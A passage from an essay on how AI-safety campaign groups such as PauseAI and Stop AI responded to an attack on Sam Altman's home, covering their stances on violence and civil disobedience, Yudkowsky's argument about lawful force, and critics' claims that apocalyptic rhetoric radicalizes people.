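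The main campaign groups reject violence. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The suspect had posted 34 messages on the group's public forum over about two years, but PauseAI says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writes that the vast majority of prominent people who fear extinction from AI have for years condemned violence, except what a state needs to enforce its laws.

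The groups disagree about breaking the law peacefully. PauseAI forbids it. Stop AI, a smaller group whose founders came from PauseAI, favors civil disobedience like that of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Blocking a doorway does far less harm than throwing a firebomb, so it needs a much weaker justification, but protesters still have to consider whether it will win people over or annoy them. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that one of Stop AI's cofounders disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader during a dispute in which he had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The group says it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

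Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would use force too, since governments would have to be ready to destroy illegal data centers. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published three days after the attack, he argues that lawful force is different because people can predict and avoid it. A country can stay safe by obeying a known rule, but an executive can't know what would satisfy a stranger with a firebomb. The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't by itself show that airstrikes would be proportionate.

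Critics still blame the movement's language for the violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter about AI panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. She may be right about some of them, and campaigners should be careful how they speak to people in distress. But if the danger is real, they can't warn the public without frightening some people. PauseAI argues that frightened people need a peaceful way to act and are more likely to act alone without one. Telling people that AI is inevitable may also do as much harm as warning them of doom. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. If AI companies tell frightened people that no lawful action can stop the industry, those people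 have one less reason to obey the law.
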